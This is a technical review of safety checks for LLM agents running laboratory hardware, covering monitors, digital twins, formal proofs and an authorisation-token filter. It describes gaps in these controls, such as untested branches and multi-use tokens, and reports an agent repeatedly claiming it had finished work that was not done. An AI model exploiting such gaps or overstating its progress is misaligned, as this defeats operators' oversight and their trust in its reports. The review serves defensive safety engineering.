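In Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry system, a technician must log in locally and certify the vial layout before any chemistry can begin. This is a sensible use of a person, because the software cannot otherwise confirm that the right chemical is in each position. But the certificate covers the layout only at the time of the check, and one campaign ran for five days and 23 experiments, so someone could have moved a vial after the check.

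A hold before every pipetting step would bring back the delays that led Mandal and colleagues to reject human review. The system therefore needs a record of which steps are irreversible. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose marking such operations as "non-compensable" in each device's machine-readable description. The software could then require a higher level of approval or forbid automatic retries. For a pipette, the material also needs to be marked, because the operation is the same for every liquid.

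### Monitoring a step that has already begun

A run-time monitor reads sensors during a step and stops the step if a condition fails. It can stop a pipette halfway through a transfer, but it cannot separate an extract and an enzyme that have already mixed. After they mix, rectification is limited to protecting people and equipment, preserving the remaining material, and recording what happened so that someone can decide whether the sample is still usable.

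The language model is usually too slow to monitor a run. If a reactor warms by 2 °C per second and the model takes ten seconds to respond, the temperature rises by 20 °C in that time. Even a fast monitor has to allow for delay in the equipment. At the same heating rate, if damage begins at 100 °C and the equipment needs three seconds to stop the heating, the monitor must act at 94 °C or below, with a further margin for heat already stored in the apparatus.

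A model can still help with problems that can wait for its next call, such as a failed measurement, but an overheating reactor can't wait that long. Möller and colleagues run each campaign as a background task, and a monitoring program passes important events to the agent at its next model call or wakes it if it is idle. In a campaign to adjust how droplets spread on a surface, the agent found and corrected a measurement failure partway through.

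Some processes happen too fast for any software to respond. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which uses an electric current to heat a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Protection has to come from the equipment's design, for example by limiting the energy available. Pressure vessels similarly have rupture disks, which burst and release pressure even if the control system has failed.

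### Timeouts and abort procedures

A timeout occurs when a controller sends a command and receives no reply within a set period. The command may never have arrived, it may still be running, or it may have finished and the reply was lost. Resending "set the block to 37 °C" does no harm in any of these cases, but resending "add 40 microlitres" could double the dose.

Zhang and colleagues propose three return states to reduce this uncertainty. "Accepted" means the command has entered the device's queue, "completed" means its completion condition holds, and "failed" means the device or the connection cannot finish it. Each command also carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving software recognise and ignore repeats. If the software has lost its record of past keys, the controller should check what happened, for example by weighing the plate, before it retries.

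An abort procedure is also a protocol, and its steps must run in a safe order. Cutting the power during a transfer could leave a pipette tip in the well, where the next deck movement would hit it. For the enzyme reaction, a reasonable abort would stop new commands, withdraw the tip, bring the plate to a holding temperature and save the readings. Engineers should write and test this procedure before the run, because one drafted by a language model during an emergency would be unchecked.

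### When "off" is the dangerous choice

The safe state depends on what the equipment is doing when it stops:

| Process | Effect of switching everything off | Usually safer |
|---|---|---|
| Ions in a radio-frequency trap | the ions escape | keep the drive on and stop new operations |
| Enzyme reaction on a heating block | the enzyme keeps working as the plate cools slowly | cool the plate to 4 °C or heat it to 95 °C |
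| Reaction that releases heat | cooling and stirring stop while the reaction continues | stop the feed, keep cooling and stirring |
| Living cells in an incubator | the cells cool and may die | maintain the temperature and gas supply |

The right choice can depend on the fault. If the amplifier that drives an ion trap is overheating, switching it off is probably correct, because reloading ions is easier than replacing electronics. Cooling the enzyme reaction may allow it to resume later, whereas heating it to 95 °C ends it but preserves what it has produced so far.

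Zhang and colleagues' sample description of a heater lists "set safe temperature" as its recovery action, which is better than "off". But the heater's permitted range is 4 to 150 °C, and no single temperature in that range suits every material. The protocol should specify the safe temperature, which may differ between steps.

### Checks after a step

A check after each step compares the measured result with the intended one before the next step begins. It runs too late to prevent the step it examines, but it can keep an error in that step from affecting later ones.

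Dividing an irreversible step into smaller ones makes this check more useful. In Wang and colleagues' pH task, the target is about pH 5. One stored lesson is to add about 8 grams of acid to a solution starting at pH 7.74, then measure again before adding more. The robot can add more acid if the first portion is too small, but if the portion is too large, adding a base to bring the pH back up leaves extra salt in the solution. The salt may not matter when pH is the only target, but it would interfere with the electrical conductivity target in another of their tasks, which sets targets for both.

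A check is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 vision-based systems that judged whether a robot had completed a manipulation. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. Mass spectrometry could not tell them apart, so the automated system continued and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which distinguishes molecules by structure.

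Results can also end up attached to the wrong experiment. Möller and colleagues' droplet platform sends replies without identifiers over a shared channel, so their software runs one experiment at a time and accepts a measurement only if the formulation in the reply matches the one it requested.

### Safe-SDL's three layers

*Safe-SDL* combines checks from several of these positions in one architecture. AI models propose experiments in the planning layer. The orchestration layer contains a "safety kernel" that decides whether each operation may proceed. The execution layer controls the hardware and rejects commands that break its local limits.

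The kernel compares proposals with an operational design domain, a set of conditions within which the laboratory is supposed to be safe. These include equipment limits, chemical compatibility and the required order of steps. Each operation then passes through a procedure called CRUTD:

1. Create: the planner requests a change, and the system logs the request.
2. Read: the system locks the resources and records the current sensor readings.
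3. Undergo: a digital twin simulates the whole path to the target, including temporary violations along the way.
4. Test: the kernel compares the simulated path with the safety limits.
5. Do: the hardware acts, and the system aborts if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. Confirm: the system checks the result and releases the locks.

The procedure borrows from database transactions, which either finish completely or leave the data as they were, so *Safe-SDL* lists "rollback" among the responses to a failure. If a failure occurs during Do, rollback can restore the software's locks and plans but often not the material. For example, a laboratory cannot take a reagent back out of a mixture.

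During execution, *Safe-SDL* relies on control barrier functions. The function h is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. A controller then chooses the input u that is closest to the agent's request, u_AI, while limiting how fast h may fall:

`minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ·h`

Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 °C, so h is 100 minus the temperature, and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 80 °C, h is 20 and the temperature may rise by at most 2 °C per minute. At 95 °C the maximum is 0.5 °C per minute, and at 100 °C it is zero. If the agent requests 5 °C per minute at 80 °C, the controller lowers the rate to 2 °C per minute, whereas a gate would reject the command. The controller should report the change to the agent, since a slower rise may alter the experiment.

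This method only works if some available input can keep the system safe. If the reaction still heats itself by 3 °C per minute at 80 °C with the heater off and the cooling at maximum, no setting meets the condition. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that it assumes the controls have enough influence.

Its catalyst example shows why an earlier gate is necessary. An agent proposes adding all the catalyst at once, and the digital twin predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C. The kernel rejects the command and prompts the agent to slow the addition. The agent then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this command passes. Once all the catalyst is in the reactor, a barrier function might have no effective action left to take.

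*Safe-SDL* is inconsistent about where the barrier functions run. Its overview places them in the orchestration layer with the kernel, while a later passage places them in the execution layer on dedicated hardware. The second arrangement is safer because a kernel crash would not disable them.

The evidence for the framework as a whole is thin. *Safe-SDL* calls the catalyst case a documented intervention but does not identify the reaction or report measurements from a real reactor. It also cites existing laboratory software with similar features, and tests in which language models failed to recognise laboratory hazards. Those tests support the need for checks outside the model but do not show that the framework works. The paper describes itself as version 1.0 and leaves deployment results to later versions.

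### The framework for auditable laboratories

Zhang and colleagues' framework, from October 2026, also has a component called Safe-SDL, and the two papers share a corresponding author. This version checks each command's format and whether resources are available before dispatch. It then monitors the run using signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that measurements must meet over time. The sample rule requires the temperature and contact force to stay below their limits, and the robot to keep a minimum distance from protected glassware, throughout a given period.

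The monitor divides each reading's distance from its limit by a scale the designers chose, which gives a margin without units. It then uses the smallest margin, so plenty of clearance around the glassware cannot compensate for a temperature too close to its limit. For example, if the temperature is 38 °C, the limit is 40 °C and the scale is 10 °C, the temperature margin is (40 − 38) / 10 = 0.2. If the margins for force and clearance are 0.4 and 1.0, the overall margin is 0.2. With a required minimum of 0.25, the monitor would intervene even though every reading is still within its limit.

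Stale sensor data or the loss of a regular "heartbeat" signal also triggers a response. This matters during long waits, when no new command arrives to prompt a check. Ten minutes into a 30-minute incubation, the monitor can confirm that the rule has held so far, but not that it will hold for the full period. Zhang and colleagues do not use predicted readings to decide this in advance.

A controller with seven states connects these checks. In a normal cycle, it moves through Observed, Proposed, Gated, Dispatched and Verified. The other two states are SafeAbort and Compensated. The controller enters Compensated only after confirming that a recovery action worked. The controller's states also track whether a device has acknowledged and completed a command, which BioProAgent's states do not.

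Zhang and colleagues write that monitoring should run independently of the model, but the published pseudocode calls the monitor once per cycle, in the same loop that waits for the model's next proposal. Software that followed it literally would stop monitoring while the model was generating text, so a laboratory would have to run the monitor as a separate process.

Zhang and colleagues have implemented a control engine, device adapters, communication links and a database that logs commands and device events. The seven-state controller, the expanded event records and the run-time gate are still proposals, and the team has not yet trained the model that would generate the actions. They name four measures for judging the gate: how often limits are broken, how many hazardous actions it intercepts, how many normal actions it blocks, and how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state after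 a fault. They have not yet reported hardware results for any of these measures.

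## What can each kind of verifier detect, and what does it miss?

Suppose an LLM agent writes a program that makes two transfers of 200 microlitres (µL) into a well that holds 360 µL. The second transfer would spill 40 µL, possibly into neighbouring samples. Whether a verifier rejects this program depends on the information it uses.

### Format and type checks

A format check compares a program with a description of the commands the equipment accepts. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses one as the first filter on programs that language models write for a robotic laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory. Each step of a program names a robot, an action and the action's arguments. The laboratory's control software, MADSci, checks that no required field is missing, that the robot exists, that it can perform the action, and that the arguments match what the robot accepts.

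This check catches a command to a device the laboratory doesn't own, but it misses a wrong value of the right type. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of code that moves a motor to +10 instead of −10. The overflow program also passes, because both of its transfers are well formed.

### Limits on single commands

A limit check compares the values in one command at a time with the hardware registry, which is how BioProAgent's rule engine caught the centrifuge speed. If the registry's limit for the pipette is 1,000 µL, both 200 µL transfers pass.

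Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. A limit of 180 µL would block this program, but it would also block a single 200 µL transfer into an empty well, which is safe. It would still allow three transfers of 180 µL, which would overflow the well. A check of single commands can't detect this fault because it results from the combination of commands.

### Rules that track state

A stateful check keeps a record of what earlier commands have done. For a well, the record is a running volume:

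`volume after = volume before + amount added − amount removed`

The check requires this volume to stay between 0 and 360 µL.

| Command | Limit check (at most 1,000 µL) | Recorded volume afterwards | Stateful check (at most 360 µL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 200 µL to the empty well | pass | 200 µL | pass |
| Add 200 µL to the same well | pass | 400 µL | fail |

The record has to follow the order of the commands. If the robot removed 100 µL between the two transfers, the well would end up with 300 µL and never overflow. A rule that only added up the amounts dispensed would wrongly reject that program.

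The order of movements also matters. *Safe-SDL* specifies that a pipette should approach a well along the x-axis, then the y-axis, then the z-axis, and withdraw in the reverse order. A sideways movement within the robot's range can still cause a collision if the tip is in the well.

A record can also include past failures. The flow-chemistry software that Möller and colleagues describe waits for a person when the same fault occurs twice in a row. It identifies a fault by the type of error and the device or parameter involved. It ignores the text of the error message because the volumes and times in it differ each time. The software keeps the count when the server restarts, so restarting can't clear the robot to continue.

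The volume tracker must also keep its state between scripts. Suppose the agent splits the overflow program into two scripts with one transfer each. If the tracker assumes the well is empty at the start of each script, both scripts pass and the well still overflows.

### VERID's record of the deck

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system built at Google. It extends PyLabRobot, an open-source package that tracks volumes and tips within a single script. VERID keeps its record between scripts and stores the position, shape and contents of every item on a liquid handler's deck, including the height of the liquid in each well.

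An agent submits its program in blocks, and each block must pass a simulated run:

1. VERID copies the current record of the deck.
2. It executes the block on the copy, updating volumes, tips and positions, and skips through any waiting periods.
3. It rejects the block if a step is impossible or breaks a rule, for example by overflowing a well, drawing from an empty one or pipetting into a covered plate.
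4. When the agent sends an accepted block to the hardware, VERID checks it again against the live record.

In one case study, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent then mixed the liquid with seven tips, which spanned 63.0 mm, and took its samples in two groups of four.

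The revised program fitted the trough but gave wrong measurements. The seven mixing tips retained a film of concentrated dye that later washed into the wells. This added about 4.9 µL (roughly 41 per cent) to 12 µL transfers. The eighth channel had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, but seemed to deliver too little compared with the others. To find the cause, the agent repeated the mixing with a different channel left dry, and the apparent shortfall moved to that channel.

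VERID's simulation also passed a dilution series in which the liquid never mixed properly. Each step should have halved the concentration, but the measured reduction was only 1.4- to 1.8-fold. An operator found from video of the wells that the tips were working at the very bottom, where dense dye collected, and that some were pressed against the floor and partly blocked. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing over the full depth increased the reduction to 1.92- to 1.99-fold.

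The record lists how much liquid each well should contain, but doesn't show whether the liquid is mixed or whether some has stayed on a tip. Delley and colleagues tested VERID with dyes and water in three case studies. The trough example shows that the check can work on a real liquid handler, but they don't report what proportion of faulty programs VERID rejects.

### PRISM's twin of the robots

A digital twin can model moving parts as well as quantities. Hsu and colleagues built theirs in NVIDIA Omniverse, a 3D simulation platform. They added solid surfaces and working joints to design files for a liquid handler, a robot arm and several other instruments, then arranged the models to match the real laboratory. MADSci runs as usual but sends its commands to the simulated robots.

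The simulation stops if objects collide unexpectedly, if a robot reaches for a missing plate, or if a position is out of reach. It then sends the language model an English description of the problem that names the objects involved, and the model revises the program.

Six models each wrote a program for copying DNA by PCR, and five left out the commands to open the PCR machine and the plate reader before inserting a plate. A format check does not detect the omission because every command is valid. In the simulation, the arm drives the plate into a closed lid.

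GPT-5 wrote an acceptable program on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two simulated runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite needed three. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may make the lid error less often.

Flash-Lite's accepted program never peeled the sealing film off the plate before the plate reader measured the samples. The arm can move a sealed plate without colliding with anything, so the simulation did not flag the omission. A researcher noticed it and wrote an error message by hand, and Flash-Lite then added the step. A one-line stateful rule requiring a plate to be unsealed before it is read would have caught this without a three-dimensional model.

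The overflow program would also pass Hsu and colleagues' simulation, because the simulation does not model liquids. It doesn't model chemical or biological processes either, so a researcher reviews every program that passes.

The team ran one PCR program on the real equipment without intervention. The test wells showed strong amplification and the control wells stayed at baseline, in line with results from the same test done by hand. This shows that an accepted program can work, but one successful run gives little evidence of how often the simulation accepts a program that would fail.

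The twin also takes a lot of work to build and is slow to run. Its builders had to measure the real robots' joints and add collision surfaces to each model. The simulated robots move in real time, whereas VERID can skip through an incubation.

### EnvTrace's twin of a beamline

EnvTrace, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, models the control signals of a synchrotron beamline but not its geometry. The beamline directs intense X-rays at a sample. The simulated motors and heaters have the same control variables as the real ones, so the laboratory's own code runs on the simulation unchanged. Each simulated motor keeps its position after a move, so the next command starts from there.

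van der Vleuten and colleagues use the twin to grade code from language models against a correct reference program:

1. They run the reference program and log every change as a variable, a value and a time.
2. They run the model's program and log it in the same way.
3. An algorithm aligns the two logs and calculates the match rate, the fraction of operations with the right variable and the right value.
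4. Further calculations compare the timing and, for heating tasks, the temperature curve.

The total score for a task without heating is:

`score = 0.8 × match rate + 0.2 × timing score`

For heating tasks, the match rate counts for 0.6, and timing and temperature for 0.2 each.

Suppose a program makes ten motor movements with perfect timing, but sends one motor to +10 instead of −10. Its match rate is 0.9 and its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. That is a reasonable grade for comparing models, but a gate that accepted any program above 0.9 would let the wrong movement through. BioProAgent multiplies its check results together, so it would give such a program zero. van der Vleuten and colleagues also report a stricter pass-or-fail measure.

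Comparing logs can penalise correct programs too. If the task is to measure a sample every 20 °C while heating it to 200 °C, one program might set 200 °C as the target and measure along the way, while another might set a series of targets 20 °C apart. Both are correct, but their logs differ. EnvTrace therefore uses the reference program that gives the highest score when a task has several.

The team tested more than 30 models and found that many of the best approached human performance at writing control code quickly. However, new experiments usually have no reference program, and a laboratory that had one could simply run it. A laboratory can still use the twin for a trial run before the experiment, as the Duke team does with its simulator for trapped ions, but it must then check the log against other rules or have a person judge it.

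EnvTrace's twin doesn't reproduce the exact physics of heating, so it could pass a program that makes a real heater overshoot. It also sends commands classed as non-essential to a dummy device that ignores them, so a mistake in one of those commands would have no visible effect in the simulation.

### Language-model reviewers

A language-model reviewer reads the protocol or code as text and returns a judgement. It can detect errors that nobody has written a rule for, but it can also approve a program that cannot run.

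Hsu and colleagues switched off their simulation and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review its own program instead. They supplied a deliberately flawed plan that ended with two plates in the same plate reader. The model detected the conflict and revised the plan to move the first plate to a transfer station. On a second review, it found that this blocked the second plate and changed the plan again. It then declared the program ready, but the program still put plates into closed devices and turned some plates the wrong way round, which would have caused collisions.

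The result comes from one model and one difficult plan, but it shows the kind of error a text review can miss. The model reasoned well about plate locations but failed on lids and orientation, which the simulation is built to test.

Using a separate reviewer doesn't guarantee a correct plan either. In another of Hsu and colleagues' tests, one copy of a model wrote a PCR plan, a second criticised it and a third corrected it. They tried five models with two prompt styles each. Only three of the ten combinations, both of GPT-5's and one of Claude Opus 4.1's, produced a fully correct plan within three rounds. Some of the others had only minor formatting errors. The comparison favours GPT-5 because the reference was a plan that GPT-5 had written and a biologist had validated.

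### AEGIS's written rules for a reviewer

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave a language-model reviewer 22 written rules for common biological tests. One rule concerns PCR, where researchers include a control well with no DNA template. If DNA copies appear in that well, something has contaminated the experiment. A pipette tip that has touched the template must therefore never touch the control.

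A limit check can't detect this error, because reusing a tip breaks no device limit. A search of the code for tip commands may also miss it, because a program can reuse a tip without mentioning tips, for example through the default setting of a transfer function called inside a loop. AEGIS gives the model the rules, a guide to such functions and the program. The model identifies the type of test, goes through the rules one by one, lists any affected wells and returns a verdict.

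The benchmark has 24 programs for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost liquid handler. Setty and colleagues took 11 supposedly correct programs from the manufacturer's tutorials and protocol library, and planted one error in each of the other 13. Two of the tutorials turned out to contain a real error in tip use, so the team relabelled them as faulty.

With the corrected labels, AEGIS reached an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. If the score is for verdicts on whole programs, 0.97 corresponds to one mistake in 24. Rules and model together did better than either alone, and a free open-weight model did as well as the best commercial one.

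Every planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so Setty and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of rule coverage, not of the ability to find unknown errors. The rules they describe cover contamination, step order, missing steps, and wrong sources or destinations. None of these categories includes well capacity, so AEGIS would catch the overflow only if the model happened to add up the volumes.

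### A camera on the pipette

AEGIS has a second verifier for faults that appear only during the run, such as a missing tip or an incomplete transfer. Industrial liquid handlers, which cost $100,000 to $300,000, detect many of these faults by measuring the pressure in each pipetting channel. The OT-2 has no pressure sensors, so Setty and colleagues monitored it with a webcam.

The system takes four images of each transfer: as the pipette draws up liquid, as it moves, as it dispenses and just afterwards. A statistical model built from images of normal transfers then reconstructs the new images. A poor reconstruction suggests that something unusual has happened. The system sends unclear cases to a vision-language model.

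In live tests with five trials per condition, the camera system detected a missing tip every time. It detected incomplete transfers of red and yellow dye in three of five trials each. When the vision-language model examined every transfer, it detected all ten incomplete dye transfers, but the projected cost rose from $1.63 to $10.33 per plate. With water, the standard system detected none of the five incomplete transfers, and examining every transfer detected only one, with low confidence. This is a serious limit because many laboratory reagents are as clear as water.

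In a separate test on 62 recorded transfers, the F1 score was 0.71 for the large pipette and 0.47 for a small one, whose tip the camera could not resolve well.

The OT-2 took about 13 seconds to stop because it pauses only between protocol steps, and by then the faulty transfer had already gone into the well. The camera would probably miss the carryover in VERID's trough experiment, because a tip with a thin film of dye moves normally.

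### Formal proof

Tests and simulations try particular cases, whereas a formal proof covers every case within stated limits. Suppose the overflow program adds a volume v twice, and v can be anything from 100 to 200 µL. Trials with 100, 150 and 175 µL would all pass. A solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, would return a counterexample such as v = 190 when given the overflow condition 2v > 360. If the program limited v to 180 µL, the solver would establish, without trying each value, that none satisfies the condition. This would prove that the two transfers cannot overflow a well that starts empty.

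*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applied the Z3 solver to 174 control programs written by a language model. The programs control a simulated steel mill, which flattens a hot slab in several passes. Steel rolling resembles irreversible laboratory work because the mill cannot thicken a slab that it has rolled too thin.

The audit translates each Python program into formulas and adds the permitted range of each input. It then uses Z3 to search for an input that would break a given rule. If no such input exists, the rule holds for all permitted inputs. If the translator can't handle part of the code, the audit runs the program on 207 test inputs instead. The audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

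Z3 proved that all 174 programs follow three safety rules: a program never rolls the slab below its target thickness, never exceeds the limit on how much one pass may remove, and never requests a negative reduction. This perfect result is less impressive because the simulator gives the program a list of permitted reductions at each step and enforces it. The list already excludes any reduction that would make the slab too thin, so Z3 only had to show that permitted reductions satisfy the three rules.

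The proofs also don't cover rules nobody wrote. The best-scoring program passed all three, yet it exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 simulated cases. A simple hand-written controller did so four times. The audit's rules cover the program's requests but not the resulting forces.

The same program sometimes stopped making progress. In one run, the slab still had to lose 3.400015 mm, and the largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm. Because the remaining amount was slightly over the limit, the program skipped its finishing step and requested a 0.5 mm reduction. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the program repeated the request until the run ended. The slab never became too thin, and no rule required the program to finish. A laboratory controller with this fault could leave a sample waiting until it degraded.

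### When the proof tool is wrong

Siboni and colleagues found five faults in their own audit tool when they ran it on all 174 programs. Two of the faults put incorrect lists of permitted actions in the test inputs, so the tool wrongly reported violations in 22 programs. Two others crashed parts of the tool.

The most serious fault was in the translator for Z3. When it couldn't translate a line of code, it kept the variable's old value and continued, so Z3 correctly analyzed a program that differed from the real one. One rule required a thicker slab to receive at least as large a reduction as a thinner one. The tool reported this rule as proved for 63 programs and refuted for 45 others, but neither set of results was valid.

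The best-scoring program was among the 63. The translator had treated the program's reduction as a constant zero, which trivially satisfies the rule. The real program requested a 2.0 mm reduction for a slab 7.00 mm thick but only 0.7 mm for one 7.05 mm thick. The 207 test inputs did not reveal this violation either.

Another rule concerned the waiting time between passes. Its formula compared a fixed expression with itself and never referred to the program, so Z3 proved it for all 174 programs. After the formula was corrected, Z3 could prove it for only 98.

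The repaired translator discards any value it can't follow, and the tests check the affected rule instead. The team also added tests for the translator itself. A laboratory that relies on proofs would need similar tests, including programs with known faults that the tool must reject.

### Coverage, cost and typical misses

The cheap checks can run on every draft, and the slower ones only on drafts that pass them.

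| Verifier | What it covers | Cost | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type check | missing fields, unknown devices, wrong types of argument | almost none once the formats exist | a valid command with the wrong value |
| Per-command limit | values outside a device's range | very low, but someone must maintain the registry | two safe transfers that together overflow a well |
| Rules that track state | volumes, seals, order of steps | low to run, but the record must stay accurate | a well whose real contents differ from the record |
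| Twin that tracks quantities and deck layout | overflow, empty wells, covered plates, tips that don't fit | a quick simulated run and a detailed model of the deck | dye left on a tip, poor mixing |
| Twin of robot movements | collisions, missing plates, closed lids | three-dimensional models and a simulation in real time | a film left on a plate, any fault in the liquids |
| Twin of control signals | wrong values, order and timing | a simulated control system and, for grading, a reference program | a heater that overshoots |
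| Language-model reviewer | scientific and logical errors, especially those in its written rules | one or more model calls | closed lids, plates turned the wrong way |
| Camera during the run | missing tips, incomplete transfers of coloured liquid | a camera and, for AEGIS, about 1.63 dollars per plate | incomplete transfers of clear liquid |
| Formal proof | every input in a stated range, for the rules someone has written | a fraction of a second to run, but considerable work to build and test the translator | a missing rule, or an error in the translation |

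## How is a single command authorised before it reaches the instrument?

A verifier protects an instrument only if every command must pass through it. In the trapped-ion system at Duke University, a program called the safety filter sits between the LLM agent and the software that controls the apparatus. The agent can connect only to the filter, and that connection gives it no command line on the laboratory's computers. The agent may write any control code, but the code reaches the hardware only if the filter forwards it.

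The filter matters because the agent writes new scripts, whereas earlier agents for quantum hardware relied on human-written routines, according to *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*.

### One token for one call

The filter forwards a tool call only if the call has an authorisation token, a digital permit. A token from the automatic check covers one call with specific contents, and the filter uses it up when the call runs, so the agent cannot reuse it or apply it to a different call or to two calls at once. If the agent gets a token for a script that sets a laser's power to 30 per cent and then changes the number to 40, the token does not authorise the changed script.

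A token shows that a check took place. How thorough the check was depends on the limits that the operator entered for each device.

### The automatic path

Most scripts get their token without a person:

1. A code screen examines the script's structure without running it. It rejects scripts that contain listed constructs, such as commands that would start other programs on the host computer.
2. The filter runs the script in its simulator, on a separate machine, to get a trace of every hardware operation.
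3. The filter compares each operation with the limits for that device. The limits cover the frequency, amplitude and phase of signal generators, output voltages, and on-off pulses.
4. If any value exceeds its limit, the filter blocks the call. If every value is within its limits, the filter issues a token.

Each device has its own limits, so an operator can set tighter limits on one of two identical generators if it feeds a delicate amplifier. The filter does not use a language model, so a misleading line in an experiment log could confuse the agent but could not change whether the filter allows a given command.

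The filter checks only whether a script keeps the hardware within its limits, so a script can pass and still run a meaningless experiment. The Duke team relies on the agent to detect this from the results and try again, which works only if the laboratory can repeat the experiment.

### Blocking what the filter cannot judge

If the automatic check cannot determine whether to allow a call, for example because the script uses a device or function that has no set limits, the filter blocks the call and refers it to the operator. The operator can issue a token for that one call, or add the device to the configuration with suitable limits so that the check also works for later scripts that use it.

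The Duke paper contradicts itself about whether its filter blocks commands to unlisted devices. It describes the filter as blocking them, but its table of the filter's boundaries lists them as out of scope and allowed through. Only the first rule is blocking by default. A laboratory that adopts the software should test which rule applies by sending a harmless command to an unlisted device.

The operators kept two especially hazardous devices out of the agent's control. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. It appears in the simulator's trace, and the filter rejects any script that operates it. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a separate power supply that is not connected to the agent. This protection is stronger because a fault in the filter could not switch the oven on. It also prevents the agent from reloading the trap by itself, so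 this was among the physical tasks left to the operator.

### When an operator has to authorise

Actions that risk irreversible damage cannot be approved automatically. The main example is switching off the trap's radio-frequency drive, which releases the ions. An operator has to issue the token for such an action separately.

Human-issued tokens can carry a quota of several uses, and they stay valid across sessions until someone revokes them. Allowing several uses is convenient for routine commands but weakens the protection for irreversible ones. Irreversible commands should have a quota of one, because an operator who allows five shutdowns of the drive approves the last four before knowing the circumstances in which they will happen.

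Instruments outside the simulator also depend on human tokens, because the filter has no trace to check. In one experiment, one of these instruments was a waveform generator that drove a magnetic coil, and the agent kept changing the waveform. If each token covers only one exact waveform, the operator has to approve every new version and a quota doesn't help, but a token that covers any waveform means approving signals that nobody has seen. A compromise would be to set limits on the generator's voltage and frequency and have software check them.

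### What the agent achieved on the real apparatus

The Duke trap held a calcium ion and a CaOH molecular ion. The lasers acted on the calcium ion, and the molecule cooled through the two ions' shared motion. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and kept its goals and notes in files because the work took many sessions.

It built calibrations in five stages: laser cooling, a search for the frequency of a narrow transition, a second, finer kind of cooling, and two measurements of how well the apparatus controls the ion's quantum state. The operator started each stage with a short request and supplied facts such as the alignment of the lasers. Four of the five stages needed no further advice.

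The finer cooling was the exception. The first measurements were noisy, so the operator told the agent to take more data and test its curve fits more strictly. The operator also asked for a faster sequence, and the agent cut it from about 80 to 19 milliseconds. Afterwards the two shared motions contained on average 0.20 and 0.45 quanta, where zero is the lowest energy that quantum mechanics allows. The ion kept its quantum phase for about 904 microseconds. These are good results, but the Duke team has not yet compared them with the laboratory's own hand-written calibrations under matched conditions.

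A harder task was to cancel the magnetic noise from the 60 Hz mains supply. Without correction, the quantum signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds. The agent measured the noise through its effect on the ion and had the waveform generator produce an opposing field. The signal then lasted about 1,480 microseconds. The two durations measure slightly different things, because the uncorrected signal collapsed and revived, while the corrected one faded steadily. Starting every measurement at the same point in the mains cycle, a separate method, gave almost the same duration as the correction, which supports the result.

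The agent first adjusted the strength and delay of the whole waveform, and it kept refining these two settings after the improvement had stalled. The coil shifts each harmonic of the mains frequency by a different amount, so no single delay can cancel them all. The operator had to steer the agent towards correcting each harmonic separately. While the agent reported several times that it had finished, the operator also chose a better measure of success and spotted errors in the curve fits that would have exaggerated the result.

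When the researchers later asked the model the same questions one at a time in a fresh session, it answered correctly. They conclude that it had the knowledge but was stuck in the approach it had developed over the long conversation. This explanation is tentative because it comes from one campaign. None of these errors broke a hardware limit, so an authorisation filter could not have caught them.

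The researchers also connected the system to a second trap at the University of Maryland. That test used the live control hardware but no ion signal, so it shows that the software works with another installation but not that the agent can calibrate that trap.

### What 631 accepted scripts show

On the Maryland system, the researchers submitted 631 realistic calibration scripts, and the filter approved all of them. With no false rejections in 631 trials, the 95 per cent upper bound p on the rate of false rejection comes from:

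`(1 − p)^631 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0047`

The true rate for scripts of this kind is therefore probably below about 0.5 per cent. The calculation treats the scripts as independent samples, but many are variations on the same few experiments, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the calculation implies.

The Duke team attributes the perfect score to the filter's deterministic rules. These explain why the same script always gets the same verdict, but that verdict can still be wrong every time. For instance, the filter rejects scripts that recognisably branch on a measurement, even when every branch is safe. The test on the 631 scripts also didn't measure false acceptance, since a filter that approved everything would have passed them too. When the researchers attacked their own filter, it blocked every violation of a configured limit within its scope, but gaps remained outside that scope.

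### One simulated measurement, many possible paths

Because the simulated photon counter always reads zero, an unsafe command can be in a branch that never runs in simulation. Suppose a script checks for light from an ion, stops if there is none, and otherwise raises the power of a laser. The simulated run stops after the check, so the trace contains no power change for the filter to examine. On the real apparatus, the ion glows and the script raises the laser power, a change the filter never examined.

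The code screen bans such branches, but it misses some ways of writing them and rules out some useful techniques, such as active reset, in which the apparatus measures an ion and applies a corrective pulse only if the ion is in the wrong state. A person could not approve each pulse, because the decision must be made far faster than anyone can read.

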